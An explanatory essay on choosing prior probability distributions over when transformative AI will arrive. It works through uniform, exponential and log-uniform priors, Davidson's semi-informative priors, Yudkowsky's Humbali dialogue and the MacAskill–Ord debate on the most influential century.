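# Choosing a prior over when transformative AI will arrive

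## What a prior over arrival dates is for

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. No one knows when or whether it will arrive, so forecasters usually give a probability distribution over future dates instead of a single year. Any such forecast starts from a prior, which is the distribution a person holds before taking into account some stated body of evidence, such as what current AI systems can do or how fast they are improving. The prior is hard to choose because there are no past arrivals of transformative AI to count.

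Suppose a person has no idea when transformative AI will arrive and says that it could be any year in the next thousand. If they give each year an equal chance, the chance is 0.1% per year, or 1% over the next ten years. They are then 99% sure that transformative AI won't arrive within a decade, and few people who say they have no idea mean to be that confident.

### A small worked distribution

The table illustrates the terms with an invented distribution over four periods. Its last column assumes that the yearly chance of arrival stays constant within each period.

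| Waiting time from today | Probability that arrival falls in the period | Cumulative probability by its end | Average probability per calendar year | Hazard rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 years | 20% | 20% | 2.0% | 2.2% |
| 10 to 30 years | 30% | 50% | 1.5% | 2.3% |
| 30 to 100 years | 30% | 80% | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| Over 100 years, or never | 20% | | | |

The cumulative probability is the chance that transformative AI has arrived by a given date. The median is the date at which that probability reaches 50%, here thirty years from now. Someone who puts 60% on "never" has no median date. Forecasters quote medians more than any other number, but a median doesn't show how the probability is spread across dates. A second person could put nothing on the first ten years and 50% on the following twenty, and would share the thirty-year median but disagree about the coming decade.

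The hazard rate is the probability of arrival in the coming year, given that it has not happened yet. It differs from the probability, as judged today, of arrival in a given later year, which also depends on arrival not happening before then. In the table, 80% of the probability remains after ten years, and 30 of those 80 points fall in the next twenty years. The hazard rate over those twenty years is therefore about 2.3% a year, slightly higher than in the first decade, even though the average probability per calendar year drops from 2.0% to 1.5%. People who confuse the two columns can easily think that a forecaster has become more pessimistic, when the forecaster has only accounted for the chance that arrival has already happened.

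Bayes' rule turns a prior into a posterior, which is the distribution after taking the evidence into account. One multiplies each row by how probable the evidence would be if arrival fell in that period, then rescales the rows to add up to 100%. Suppose a laboratory announces a result that would be twice as probable if transformative AI were less than ten years away as otherwise. The rows become 40, 30, 30 and 20, which add up to 120. After rescaling, the near-term probability (the chance of arrival within ten years) has risen from 20% to 33%. That posterior then serves as the prior for the next piece of evidence. A prior is therefore always a distribution before some particular evidence is counted, and it matters a good deal which evidence that is.

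### Which event the prior dates

Published forecasts attach dates to quite different events. Davidson's 2021 report, *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, forecasts artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than the human would cost. Either a single program or a collection of narrower ones working together would count. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord gives a median of 2038 for a larger event, the arrival of AI that could take over the world if its aims conflicted with ours and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He also quotes other people's forecasts of other events. The forecaster Ege Erdil has a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, has a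 median of 2030 for a system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

These medians answer different questions, and comparing them doesn't tell us how much the definition matters, since the forecasters differ along with the events. A survey that puts several questions to the same population gives a better comparison. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, reports the results of a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median forecast was 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Wording probably accounts for some of this 69-year gap, since a change of framing within one definition can move estimates by ten to fifteen years, according to the review, but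 it is unlikely to account for all of it.

Part of the gap arises because forecasts can refer to different stages of AI development and adoption. A company first develops a capability, firms then build it into products and workflows, and large-scale changes in productivity, employment or security come only after that. Sarma and colleagues separate these stages and point out that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. The length of these stages is disputed. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity, but software spreads faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), and sufficiently capable AI might speed up its own deployment.

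A prior for one event therefore cannot be used unchanged for another. AI cannot double the rate of technological progress before AI capable of doing so exists, so the cumulative probability of the doubling cannot exceed that of the capability at any date. Applying a prior for the capability to the doubling will overstate the near-term probability, by an amount that depends on how slow one thinks deployment is. In the survey, a prior that reaches 50% in 2047 is a fair summary of what the researchers thought about high-level machine intelligence. Applied to the full automation of labour, the same prior reaches an even chance 69 years earlier than the survey's result.

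The choice of event also affects what the prior should be built from. Davidson uses reference classes, which are sets of past cases similar enough to supply a base rate. One of his classes is technology that transforms work and society, which he notes would be the wrong class for a chess program of grandmaster strength. Another is feasible technology that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build, which fits AGI better than superintelligence. He concedes that such judgements may not respond to small changes in the milestone. The method would probably give different priors for AGI and a chess program, but it may well give the same prior for Kokotajlo's event and Erdil's, even though a careful forecaster would want a different one for each.

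No definition of transformative AI is perfectly precise. Ord compares forecasters to hikers who see a mountain rising into cloud. From the valley, "inside the cloud" is a clear and useful idea, and they pack ropes for it. Once the haze thickens around them, they can't say at which step they entered. He mentions a February 2026 article in *Nature* which argued that frontier AI already counts as AGI. Ord would set the bar higher, though he agrees that the matter has become debatable. Anyone who accepts the article's bar thinks AGI has already arrived, so they have no use for a prior over its future date. This is one reason to define the event by large changes in the world, since people will find it harder to dispute afterward whether those changes happened.

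### Which evidence the prior leaves out

Davidson uses a thought experiment to limit what evidence the prior draws on. A person goes into isolation in 1956, the year the field of AI began at the Dartmouth meeting. The only news they receive is a yearly report of how many researcher-years and how much computing power have gone into AI research, and whether anyone has built AGI yet. In 2021, what probability should they give to AGI arriving by some later year?

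The isolated person still has common sense and some history. They know that AGI is an ambitious goal with large consequences for society, and that science and engineering have produced many impressive technologies over the last few centuries. They may also object to distributions with strange shapes. Davidson's examples are that AGI should not be ten times as likely to arrive between 2050 and 2060 as in the following decade, and that success in the 501st year of trying, after 500 failures, should look less probable than success in the 51st after 50. They may not use anything about the methods or achievements of AI research. This excludes extrapolations of progress, estimates of how far we have come towards AGI, comparisons between AI systems and the brain, and the dates that AI researchers themselves expect. It even excludes the observation that today's systems are too weak for AGI to arrive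 within two or three years. Davidson calls the result a semi-informative prior. Epoch AI's *grokking semi informative priors* explains that the name reflects how little observational evidence goes into it.

A prior sets aside the best evidence for a while so that it is counted only once. In the worked distribution, suppose a forecaster has already raised the near-term probability from 20% to 33% because of a striking result. If they call the 33% their prior and then update on the same result again, they arrive at 50%. A forecaster can easily make this mistake without noticing, by letting a vague impression that AI is moving fast into the "prior" and then counting it again as evidence. Keeping the two apart also gives the forecaster a definite question to ask about later evidence. Davidson suggests that a person who starts from 5% can ask whether everything else they know points to a higher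 probability, a lower one, or in no clear direction.

Choosing a prior is a waste of time when the evidence is decisive. Davidson's example is the release date of the next iPhone when Apple has already announced it. Evidence about current AI systems doesn't currently seem that decisive. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines. Either they started with different priors or they weigh the evidence differently, and it is hard to find out which without asking them to state their priors.

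In practice, the prior relies on some of the kinds of information it is meant to exclude. In a footnote to the 2021 copy of the report from Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that published it, Davidson acknowledges that an observer in 1956 might have taken AI for a passing fad within computer science. The isolated person therefore needs to know that AI would become a serious field and keep AGI as a central aim, which only became clear later. Davidson includes the view of most relevant experts that AGI is feasible but excludes their views on when it will come, and he cites the same 2017 survey in connection with both. He also excludes estimates of the computation AGI would need, yet one of the rules in his central estimate, with an initial weight of 15%, starts from the computation that took place in the brains of all our ancestors over the course of evolution.

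The yearly bulletin about research inputs is perhaps the largest leak. Companies hire more researchers and buy more computing power partly because earlier work went well, so a person who hears that both are growing very quickly has learned something about progress. Davidson acknowledges this and says that his models do not capture it.

The separation is still useful, but one has to know what a prior omits before quoting its near-term figure. Davidson's central estimate for AGI by the end of 2036 is about 8%. Adding only the judgement, based on the AI systems of the time, that AGI would not arrive by the end of 2025 lowers the estimate to 4.6%. Many people in 2021 would have readily accepted that judgement, yet it removes over two fifths of the probability. Strictly speaking, even the 8% is a posterior, as Davidson says, because it takes into account that no one had built AGI by the end of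 2020.

### Too little room for late arrival, or for early arrival

A distribution over dates can be badly wrong at either end. A forecast by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, illustrates the risk at the far end. In February 2025 he wrote that AI systems resembling a country of geniuses would come possibly by 2026 or 2027, and "almost certainly no later than 2030". His forecast already took evidence into account, so it wasn't a prior, but a prior can have the same shape. If "almost certainly" means 95%, all the years after 2030 share the remaining 5%. The forecaster has the least reason to think about this part of the distribution, but if 2031 begins without such systems, it becomes the whole posterior, and the way it is divided among later years determines what the forecaster then believes about the arrival date.

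The shape of the prior's tail matters as well as its size. Davidson rejects the normal distribution because its tail falls so steeply that the hazard rate keeps rising. Someone using it would grow steadily more confident that success will come the next year, even after 500 years of failure.

If a prior gives near-term arrival too little probability, only very strong evidence can correct it. The person with the thousand-year spread starts with a 1% probability that arrival is less than ten years away. The laboratory result that raised the worked distribution from 20% to 33% raises this person's probability to only about 2%. To reach an even chance, they would need evidence 99 times as probable if arrival were less than ten years away as it would be otherwise, whereas someone who starts at 20% needs only a factor of four. A sceptic might have good grounds for starting at 1%, but this person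 had none, because their figure came entirely from choosing a thousand-year horizon.

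## Why an even spread over a long horizon nearly excludes the near term

Knowing nothing about when AI will arrive does not justify spreading its arrival evenly over a thousand years. Someone could defend the even spread by saying that favouring some years over others would claim knowledge they lack, and information theory offers a precise version of this defence. The same mistake appears in a common argument that forecasters who doubt their own models should expect AI later.

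### Spread over years and confidence about the decade

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is over a given set of outcomes. To calculate it, one multiplies the probability p of each outcome by the base-2 logarithm of 1/p, and adds up the results:

H = Σ p × log₂(1/p)

Entropy is measured in bits, and one bit corresponds roughly to one yes-or-no question. If each of a thousand years is equally probable, the entropy is log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, because about ten questions that each halve the candidates will find the right year. If a single year has all the probability, the entropy is zero. For a fixed list of outcomes, entropy is highest when every outcome is equally probable.

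In 1957 the physicist E. T. Jaynes turned this into a rule for choosing distributions, the maximum entropy principle. One expresses one's knowledge as constraints, then picks the distribution with the highest entropy among those that satisfy them. Jaynes argued that this is the least biased estimate the information allows, because any other choice would add information one doesn't have. For example, someone who knows only that a die has six faces should give each face a probability of one in six. If they also know that its long-run average is 4.5, instead of the usual 3.5, they should give higher faces more probability, from about 5% for a one to 35% for a six, with each face about 1.45 times as probable as the one below it.

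A uniform prior over years is the maximum entropy choice for someone who knows only the last possible year of arrival. The table compares three such priors. Its last column gives the entropy over just two outcomes, "within ten years" and "later". This entropy would be one bit if the two were equally likely.

| Horizon | Entropy over years | Median wait | Near-term probability | Entropy over "within ten years" and "later" |
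|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 6.6 bits | 50 years | 10% | 0.47 bits |
| 1,000 years | 10.0 bits | 500 years | 1% | 0.08 bits |
| 10,000 years | 13.3 bits | 5,000 years | 0.1% | 0.01 bits |

The prior with the 10,000-year horizon is the most spread out of the three, but it also gives the most confident forecast for the next decade, a 99.9% probability that transformative AI will not arrive. Each year added to the end of the horizon takes probability from all the earlier years, including the next ten. The two entropy columns therefore move in opposite directions, because a longer horizon makes the forecaster less certain about the year of arrival but more certain that it won't be soon.

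"Maximum entropy" doesn't identify a single state of ignorance, because the probabilities depend on how one lists the outcomes. Suppose someone knows only that transformative AI will arrive within a thousand years. If they list the years one by one, the probability of arrival within ten years is 1%. If they list three periods (0 to 10 years, 10 to 100 and 100 to 1,000), it is 33%. If they list only "within ten years" and "later", it is 50%.

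If a bus runs exactly every twenty minutes and a passenger who hasn't seen the timetable arrives at an arbitrary moment, the passenger should spread probability evenly over the next twenty minutes. This is right because the schedule sets the longest possible wait and nothing makes one minute of it more likely than another. For transformative AI, no one knows the longest possible wait, and there is no obvious reason to treat the 700th year from now as being as likely as the seventh.

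### Why an unlimited future has no even spread

A uniform distribution over future years must have a finite horizon. If there were no last year, any probability above zero assigned equally to every year, however small, would eventually add up to more than 100%, and a probability of zero for each year would add up to zero.

Statisticians sometimes start from a flat weighting that doesn't add up to 100%, called an improper prior. This works when later evidence narrows the range enough for the posterior to add up to 100%. Learning that AI has not arrived yet doesn't narrow it enough, because the remaining future is still unlimited. Anyone who wants an even spread therefore has to pick a last year, and the probability of arrival in the next ten years is ten divided by the number of years until then. Being ignorant of the timing, they have no reason to prefer a thousand years to ten thousand,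 although the choice changes that probability by a factor of ten.

One can avoid a last year by constraining something else. If a person fixes the mean waiting time at μ years and maximises entropy over all waiting times from zero upward, the result is the exponential distribution. To derive it, one maximises the entropy subject to two conditions, that the probabilities add up to 100% and that the mean is μ. The solution makes the logarithm of the probability density a straight line in the waiting time t. The density therefore falls by the same factor every year, much as the probabilities in the die example rise by the same factor from face to face. The two conditions then settle the remaining constants:

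density at t = (1/μ) × e^(−t/μ)

probability of arrival within T years = 1 − e^(−T/μ)

The hazard rate is constant at about 1/μ a year, where μ is the assumed mean, so the chance of arrival in the following year is the same however long we have already waited. A mean of 50 years gives a near-term probability of 18%, and a mean of 500 years gives 2%. The near-term probability therefore depends on the assumed mean as completely as it depended on the assumed horizon under the even spread.

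People have even less idea of the mean than of a plausible horizon. Forecasters usually quote medians, and the mean is extremely sensitive to remote possibilities. If the exponential prior has a mean of 50 years, moving 1% of its probability to a wait of 100,000 years lowers the near-term probability only from 18.1% to 17.9%, but raises the mean to about 1,050 years. Someone who kept only that new mean and applied the maximum entropy principle again would get a near-term probability of 0.9%. If "never" has any probability, the mean isn't finite. Fixing the median instead doesn't help, because half the probability must then fall in the unlimited time after the median, and the original problem returns.

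A prior can have high entropy without giving the near term a low probability. For example, an exponential prior with a mean of 50 years has the same average wait as a uniform prior over 100 years, but it has more entropy (7.1 bits against 6.6, with time measured in years). It also gives a higher probability of arrival within 10 years, 18% against 10%, and an earlier median, 35 years against 50.

### Humbali's argument that doubt means later

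In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about AI, published a dialogue on forecasting AGI. Most of it criticises biology-based estimates of the computing power AGI needs, but near the end a character called Humbali makes an argument that would apply to any forecaster who expects AGI early.

Yudkowsky, who appears in the dialogue as himself, declines to name a year but admits that his behaviour implies a median well before 2050. The character representing Open Philanthropy has a distribution centred on about 2050. Humbali argues that anyone with a median before 2050 puts more probability on each of the coming years, so their distribution has lower entropy and expresses more confidence. On this argument, if they might be wrong, they should spread their probability out towards maximum entropy, which moves the median later, towards 2050.

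Yudkowsky answers with a distribution whose median is 50,000 years from now. One could reach it by noting that our species has gone at least 50,000 years without building AGI, and guessing that it will take about as long again. The distribution has very high entropy, so by Humbali's reasoning it should be the humblest view available, and Humbali at first calls it too unconfident. But a median that distant implies about 99% confidence that AGI won't arrive in the next thousand years. (The exact figure depends on the distribution's shape. A uniform prior over 100,000 years assigns 1% to the next thousand years, and an exponential with the same median assigns 1.4%.) Humbali concedes that someone who claimed 99% confidence in this would be overconfident.

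Humbali then falls back on a different position. He now thinks that a spread over the next century with a median of thirty years is about as uncertain as anybody could be. Someone with a wider spread would be claiming that AGI probably won't come within thirty years, and someone with a narrower one that it probably will. But the choice of thirty years is arbitrary, because every distribution puts equal probability on arrival before and after its own median. A person with a median of ten years is as undecided about the next ten years as Humbali is about the next thirty, and the same is true of a person with a median of 300 years about the next 300. Humbali has chosen one pair of outcomes, arrival within thirty years or after, and called his indifference between them the base rate, to which everyone else must return to the extent that they doubt themselves.

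His original argument also fails at two steps. First, an earlier median doesn't require lower entropy. Suppose one forecaster spreads half the probability evenly over the next 20 years and half evenly over the following 980, while another spreads it all evenly over 60 years. The first forecaster has an earlier median (20 years against 30) but more entropy (8.1 bits against 5.9) because of the long tail. Second, adding entropy doesn't have to move the median later. A forecaster who is sure that AGI will arrive between 21 and 40 years from now, with every year equally likely, has a median of about 30 years. If they become less sure and treat all of the next 40 years as equally likely, the entropy rises by one bit, the median drops to 20 years and the near-term probability rises from zero to 25%.

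### What a doubtful forecaster should fall back on

Yudkowsky invited readers to refute Humbali before reading on. Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was one of several who posted answers. One error he considered was a forecaster updating on something that never happened. Correcting this means undoing the update, which moves the forecaster back towards their prior and can reduce entropy. For example, someone who thinks they have seen an exception to gravity becomes very unsure what a dropped phone will do. When they discover that they were mistaken, they are confident again that it will fall.

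Forecasters may instead have misjudged how probable the evidence would be under some hypothesis. Soares points out that careful reasoners can't tell in advance which way such errors run, because they would already have corrected for any bias they knew about. He thinks the most common mistake is leaving out the right hypothesis. Forecasters can allow for this by considering what the missing possibilities probably have in common, even if they can't name them. This often widens the distribution, because surprises do happen, but the added entropy is useful only for making room for them.

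Soares holds that when an error does send a forecaster back to the prior, that prior should favour simple hypotheses rather than maximise entropy, because someone with a maximum entropy prior over everything they might observe could never learn. Suppose someone gives equal probability to every possible sequence of 1,001 coin tosses. After a thousand heads in a row, they will still put the chance of another head at 50%, because their prior gave the same probability to the sequence that ends with a head as to the one that ends with a tail. Someone who gives extra weight to simple rules such as "this coin always lands heads" will soon expect another head.

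This is a good reply to Humbali, but it doesn't provide an alternative prior. A constant hazard rate is a simple hypothesis about arrival, and it is just as simple at 2% a year as at 0.2%. A preference for simplicity may rule out distributions with strange bumps, but it constrains the near-term probability much less.

Other readers made the case without relying on simplicity. One argued that a probability distribution already expresses the forecaster's uncertainty, so being told they might be wrong gives them no new information. If they learn something specific, such as that one step in their model was mistaken, they should move towards what they believed before using the model, which could be earlier or later than the model's forecast. If everyone assumed AGI was five years away, a forecaster whose model gave later dates would move to earlier ones after losing confidence in the model. Another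 reader objected to talk of "the" maximum entropy distribution, because the distribution depends on how one divides up the possibilities.

Humbali is still right about something. Models of AI progress do fail, and a forecaster who treats a model's output as their own belief leaves out the chance that the model is worthless. Suppose they put that chance at w. If the model is sound, they accept its near-term probability m. If it is worthless, they are left with their prior p. Their overall near-term probability is then

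(1 − w) × m + w × p

If a forecaster has a prior of 10% and thinks there is a 30% chance that their model is worthless, a model estimate of 60% should come down to 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10%, or 45%. Humbali wanted this kind of correction, and it can be large. But the same rule should also lead a sceptic whose model gives 2% to more than double that estimate, to 4.4%. Doubt about the model moves both estimates towards the prior of 10%, and the size of the adjustment doesn't depend on entropy.

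The effect on the sceptic depends heavily on the prior:

| Near-term probability in the prior | Model gives 60% | Model gives 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (uniform over 1,000 years) | 42.3% | 1.7% |
| 10% (uniform over 100 years) | 45.0% | 4.4% |
| 20% | 48.0% | 7.4% |

For the forecaster with the 60% model, the choice of prior matters little, since most of the correction comes from no longer trusting the model fully. For the sceptic, the prior determines whether doubting their own model raises or lowers their probability that transformative AI will arrive soon. Under the thousand-year prior, this doubt lowers it slightly. A long uniform prior chosen out of modesty therefore supports scepticism even when the argument for scepticism fails.

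If a model has a 30% chance of being worthless, and we would then fall back on a 10% prior, the near-term probability must lie between 3% and 73%, whatever the model's output. A forecast outside that range requires more than 70% trust in the model or a different prior. People will differ in their judgement of the 70%, but they have to state it separately from the forecast to do the calculation.

The discount is also easy to apply twice. If the 60% already allowed for model error, the forecaster has nothing more to subtract. Someone who has come down to 45% and then hears "but what if you're wrong?" could repeat the calculation and arrive at 34.5% without having learned anything new. Yudkowsky complains that the objection sounds just as forceful after someone has updated on it as before. He says he already moves his own dates somewhat later because events have tended to take longer than he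 guessed, and he sees no reason to move them again simply because other people's dates are later still.

Giving weight to other people's opinions, like doubting a model, can raise one's probability of both early and late arrival. Toby Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that persistent disagreement among well-informed experts should leave everyone with a wide distribution. His own 80% interval for transformative AI runs from 3 to 100 years, so he gives about 10% to the first three years. A uniform prior that also put 90% of its probability within a century would give those years only 2.7%. In a footnote on the essay's forum page, one person reports that deferring to others made their distribution a little wider and their median later, as Humbali would expect, but also raised their probability of very early arrival.

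### MacAskill and Ord on the most influential century

Two years before the dialogue, Ord had argued about a uniform prior with another philosopher, William MacAskill, though their dispute wasn't directly about the date of AI. MacAskill (2019), in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, examined the claim that ours is the century in which people can do most to affect the very long-run future. He took the most influential time to be the one when an altruist concerned with that future would most want extra resources to spend on direct work rather than to save for later.

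He derived his prior by counting centuries. Stars will keep forming for about a trillion years, and if civilisation has a 0.01% chance of lasting that long, its expected lifespan is at least a million centuries. Only one of them can be the most influential, so the prior for ours is one in a million. He accepted that early centuries might be more likely to be the most influential, but a uniform prior over just the first tenth of that history still gives ours a probability of one in 100,000.

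Raising a probability of one in 100,000 to one in ten takes evidence with a Bayes factor of about 10,000, meaning that the evidence is about 10,000 times more probable under one hypothesis than under the other. MacAskill says that a randomised trial with a conventionally significant result (a p-value of 0.05) has a Bayes factor of around 3, and that people regard 100 as decisive. He also guesses that at least one century in every hundred would have looked pivotal to those living in it, for example because of a world war or the rise of a world religion. If so, the fact that our century looks pivotal has a Bayes factor of at most 100, which raises one in 100,000 only to one in 1,000. After weighing several general features of the present, such as its fast economic growth, he put his own posterior between 0.1% and 1%, and called that range made-up and unstable.

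Ord replied underneath MacAskill's post that the conclusion depended mostly on the prior. He agreed that no available evidence would be enough to overcome a prior that low. But he thinks a prior over a range that extends indefinitely in one direction should decline along it, and that an even spread up to an arbitrary end is usually a mistake. He also favored a declining prior here because some of the events that would make a century uniquely influential, such as human extinction or a permanent lock-in of one set of values, can happen only once. If the chance per century is known and constant, the probability that such an event first happens in a given century falls exponentially with time. If the chance is unknown, the probability falls more slowly.

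Ord illustrated the difference with Laplace's rule of succession, which gives an event that has not happened in n trials a 1/(n + 2) chance of happening in the next one. Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the chance for this century would be about 1 in 2,000. Ord would rather measure time in lives than in centuries, and about a twentieth of all people who have ever lived are alive now. On that scale the rule gives about 5%, or 2.5% with a variant he prefers. This is thousands of times MacAskill's figure, and ordinary evidence could raise it above 10%.

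MacAskill objected that Laplace's rule gives absurd answers when applied to superlatives. The first person ever to live would have to put 50% on being the strongest person ever, even if they knew that billions of others would follow. He also argued that the probabilities don't add up to 100%. If there will be exactly three people, one of them must be the most influential, but the rule gives the three a total of only 75%. Finally, he objected that the result depends on when one starts counting. Starting from the information age, the industrial revolution or the origin of our species would give different figures for the coming century.

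He also noticed that Ord's prior was about whether a lock-in or an extinction would happen this century, while his own was about whether this century is the most influential of all. Ord accepted part of this, saying that he would not use the rule for superlatives when the total number of people is fixed, only when that number is radically unknown or when one occurrence prevents later ones.

Another participant in the same discussion explained the distinction more simply by pointing out that the first year in which anyone is named Steve will probably come early in history, whereas the year with the most Steves could come at any time. The arrival of transformative AI is a first occurrence, so Ord's argument applies to it more directly than to the most influential century, and MacAskill's objection about the strongest person doesn't apply. The objection about the starting date still applies,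 because Laplace's rule requires choosing a beginning, just as a uniform prior requires choosing an end.

Ord's other criticism was that MacAskill's prior implies almost no chance of extinction or lock-in in the next century because it assumes a very long future. That assumption is a weak basis for dismissing the risk, since a 0.01% chance of lasting a trillion years is compatible with a 50% chance of extinction within a hundred years. Another response, *Thoughts on whether we're living at the most influential time in history*, makes a similar point. If the risk of extinction is the same in every century, it is more reasonable to infer from a noticeable risk now that humanity has no long future than to infer from a possible long future that the risk now is tiny. The essay also argues that early periods of a long history may quite plausibly be influential, and that the surprising part is that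 we live in one.

In March 2020 MacAskill corrected his post to say that the prior is 1/n if civilisation lasts for n centuries, so the overall figure depends on how probable each length is. The same applies to dates of AI. Suppose someone can't decide between horizons of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 years and gives each a third. They should average the near-term probabilities, 10%, 1% and 0.1%, which gives 3.7%. Averaging the horizons instead would give 3,700 years and a near-term probability of only 0.27%. Nearly all of the 3.7% comes from the 100-year horizon, so someone who is unsure how long the horizon is can't hold the near-term probability that a long one implies unless they are almost certain that the short ones are wrong.

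By the end of the exchange, MacAskill and Ord were closer in their views than in their numbers. MacAskill was sympathetic to a prior that favours early times, but he thought it too extreme to give every tenfold stretch of time the same probability, which Ord regards as equivalent to his own approach. Ord called his formula mainly an illustration and said his main point was only that the prior should decline. They did not settle how fast it should decline, and Ord wrote that he was not sure how to do so.

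## Spreading probability over orders of magnitude of waiting time

A prior that gives every tenfold stretch of waiting time the same probability is flat in the logarithm of years, though its probability per year declines. It gives the nine years from year 1 to year 10 as much probability as the 900 years from year 100 to year 1,000. A uniform prior from year 1 to year 1,000 puts 90% of its probability in those 900 years and less than 1% in the first nine. No prior over this range is flat in both years and the logarithm of years, so a forecaster who wants to express ignorance has to choose one of the two scales.

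### Indifference depends on the scale

The principle of indifference assigns equal probability to possibilities that one has no reason to distinguish. Its results, like those of maximum entropy, depend on how one divides up the possibilities. Philosophers call this dependence the partition problem.

Suppose two forecasters have the same information and both think that transformative AI will take between 1 and 100 years. The first spreads probability evenly over the waiting time and gets a 9% probability of arrival within ten years. The second spreads probability evenly over speed, meaning the share of the distance that remains today that the field covers each year. Speeds range from 1% a year, for a wait of 100 years, to 100% a year, for a wait of one year. Arrival within ten years requires a speed of at least 10%, so the second forecaster gives it a probability of 91%.

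The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published the best-known case in 1889. He asked how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The answer depends on how one draws the chord. It is 1/3 if one picks the chord's two ends at random on the circumference, 1/2 if one picks its distance from the centre at random, and 1/4 if one picks its midpoint at random from the whole disc.

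Jaynes (1968) pointed out in *Prior Probabilities* that the usual entropy formula for a continuous quantity also gives different results when the scale changes. Take waits between 1 and 1,000 years. If the wait is measured in years, a distribution that is uniform over years has 10.0 bits of entropy, and one that is uniform over the logarithm has 7.8. If the wait is measured by its base-10 logarithm, the order reverses, with 0.2 bits for the first and 1.6 for the second. Someone who wants the least committed distribution, meaning the one with the most entropy, would therefore choose differently depending on the scale.

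Jaynes derived a corrected formula by starting from a list of separate outcomes and making the list ever finer. The correction introduces a function m(t), which describes how densely the outcomes lie at each point t:

H = −∫ p(t) × log(p(t)/m(t)) dt

This entropy stays the same when the scale changes. But if a person knows only the earliest and latest possible dates, the distribution that maximises this entropy is proportional to m(t). The result reproduces the scale they had already chosen, so they need some other argument for choosing it.

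### Ignorance of the time scale

The geophysicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed such an argument in the 1930s. For a quantity that must be positive, he recommended a density proportional to 1/t, which spreads probability evenly over the logarithm of t, because people can often choose between using a quantity and using one of its powers. *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008), a commentary on his main book, gives the example of the charge of an electron, which some methods measure directly and others measure as its square. The prior keeps the same form under any such change, including the change from t to 1/t, so the two forecasters above would agree if they both used it. Ten years is halfway between 1 and 100 years on a logarithmic scale, so both would give a near-term probability of 50%.

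Jaynes gave the argument a firmer basis by starting from the requirement that people with the same information should assign the same probabilities. He imagined two observers who want to estimate how often some event occurs, and whose watches run at different speeds. If neither knows anything about the time scale, they have the same information, so they must use the same function for their priors even though their units differ.

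The same reasoning applies to a waiting time. Suppose one person counts in years and another in decades. If neither has any idea of the time scale, the first must give a wait of one to two years the same probability that the second gives to one to two decades. As they are describing the same event, each must also consider those two periods equally probable. For a change of units by any factor k, the density f must satisfy

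f(t) = k × f(kt)

Setting t = 1 gives f(k) = f(1)/k, so the density is proportional to 1/t. Jaynes argued that anyone who uses a different density must know something about the time scale, because the problem would look the same in any units to someone who knew nothing about it.

Powers and logarithms don't require choosing a number of years, which is a good reason to prefer the logarithmic scale if one really is ignorant of the time scale. One can still object that the logarithm is just another arbitrary scale. The commentary on Jeffreys notes that his prior does change under transformations other than powers, even ones that keep the quantity positive. For example, one could spread probability evenly over t/(t + 30), which rises from zero towards one as the wait gets longer. This gives a near-term probability of 10/40, or 25%. But the 30 is a number of years, and someone ignorant of the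 time scale has no grounds for choosing it over 3 or 300.

It is hard to believe that anyone has no idea of the time scale, because such a person would consider a wait of one to ten seconds as likely as one of one to ten years, or of one to ten billion years. The 1/t prior is also improper, because its total grows without limit at both ends. Any finite range of waits then gets a probability of zero, which Jeffreys accepted on the grounds that zero probability doesn't mean impossibility. *Axioms for the Measure of Evidence* (2025) describes his prior as the most widely accepted solution for quantities of this kind, but says many people view it with suspicion because it conflicts with the axioms of probability. To get a usable number for the next decade, a forecaster can treat 1/t as the limit of a proper prior that covers several orders of magnitude around the values of interest, as *Bayesian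 Inference in Processing Experimental Data* recommends.

### The log-uniform prior and its lower bound

A log-uniform prior is a density proportional to 1/t between an earliest wait L and a latest wait U. The probability of arrival within T years is the share of the logarithmic range that lies below T:

P(arrival within T years) = log(T/L) / log(U/L)

| Earliest wait (L) | Latest wait (U) | Probability within one year | Near-term probability | Median wait |
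|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1,000 years | 0% | 33% | 32 years |
| 1 year | 10,000 years | 0% | 25% | 100 years |
| 0.1 years | 1,000 years | 25% | 50% | 10 years |
| 0.01 years | 1,000 years | 40% | 60% | 3 years |

The upper bound matters much less than under a uniform prior. Raising it from 1,000 to 10,000 years lowers the near-term probability from 33% to 25%, whereas the same change under a uniform prior divides the probability by ten. A forecaster who kept the lower bound at one year would need an upper bound of 10^100 years to get the probability down to 1%.

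The hidden assumption is now in the lower bound. A bound of 0.01 years is less than four days, and a prior that starts there gives a 20% probability to arrival between four days and five weeks from now. Most people would reject that and raise the bound, which lowers the near-term probability to 33% with a bound of one year and 21% with a bound of three. To choose between these bounds, they have to judge how close present systems are to transformative AI, which Davidson deliberately keeps out of the prior.

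A log-uniform prior also needs a starting point for the wait, and Jaynes's argument doesn't provide one, because changing the units of time doesn't move the starting point. The table counts from today. If a forecaster instead counts from 1956, when the field of AI began, and sets an upper bound of 1,000 years after that date, seventy years have already passed without transformative AI. The probability of arrival in the next ten years is then log(80/70) / log(1,000/70), or 5%. The lower bound no longer matters, provided it is below 70 years, but changing the starting point has reduced the ten-year probability from 33% to 5%.

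Another drawback of counting from today is that the starting date keeps moving. A forecaster who adopts the first prior in the table and updates it by Bayes' rule after five years without arrival will assign a 21% probability to arrival within the following ten years. One who starts again with a fresh log-uniform prior will assign 33%, and could keep restarting at 33% for centuries. A fixed starting date avoids this problem, but the forecaster has to choose the date.

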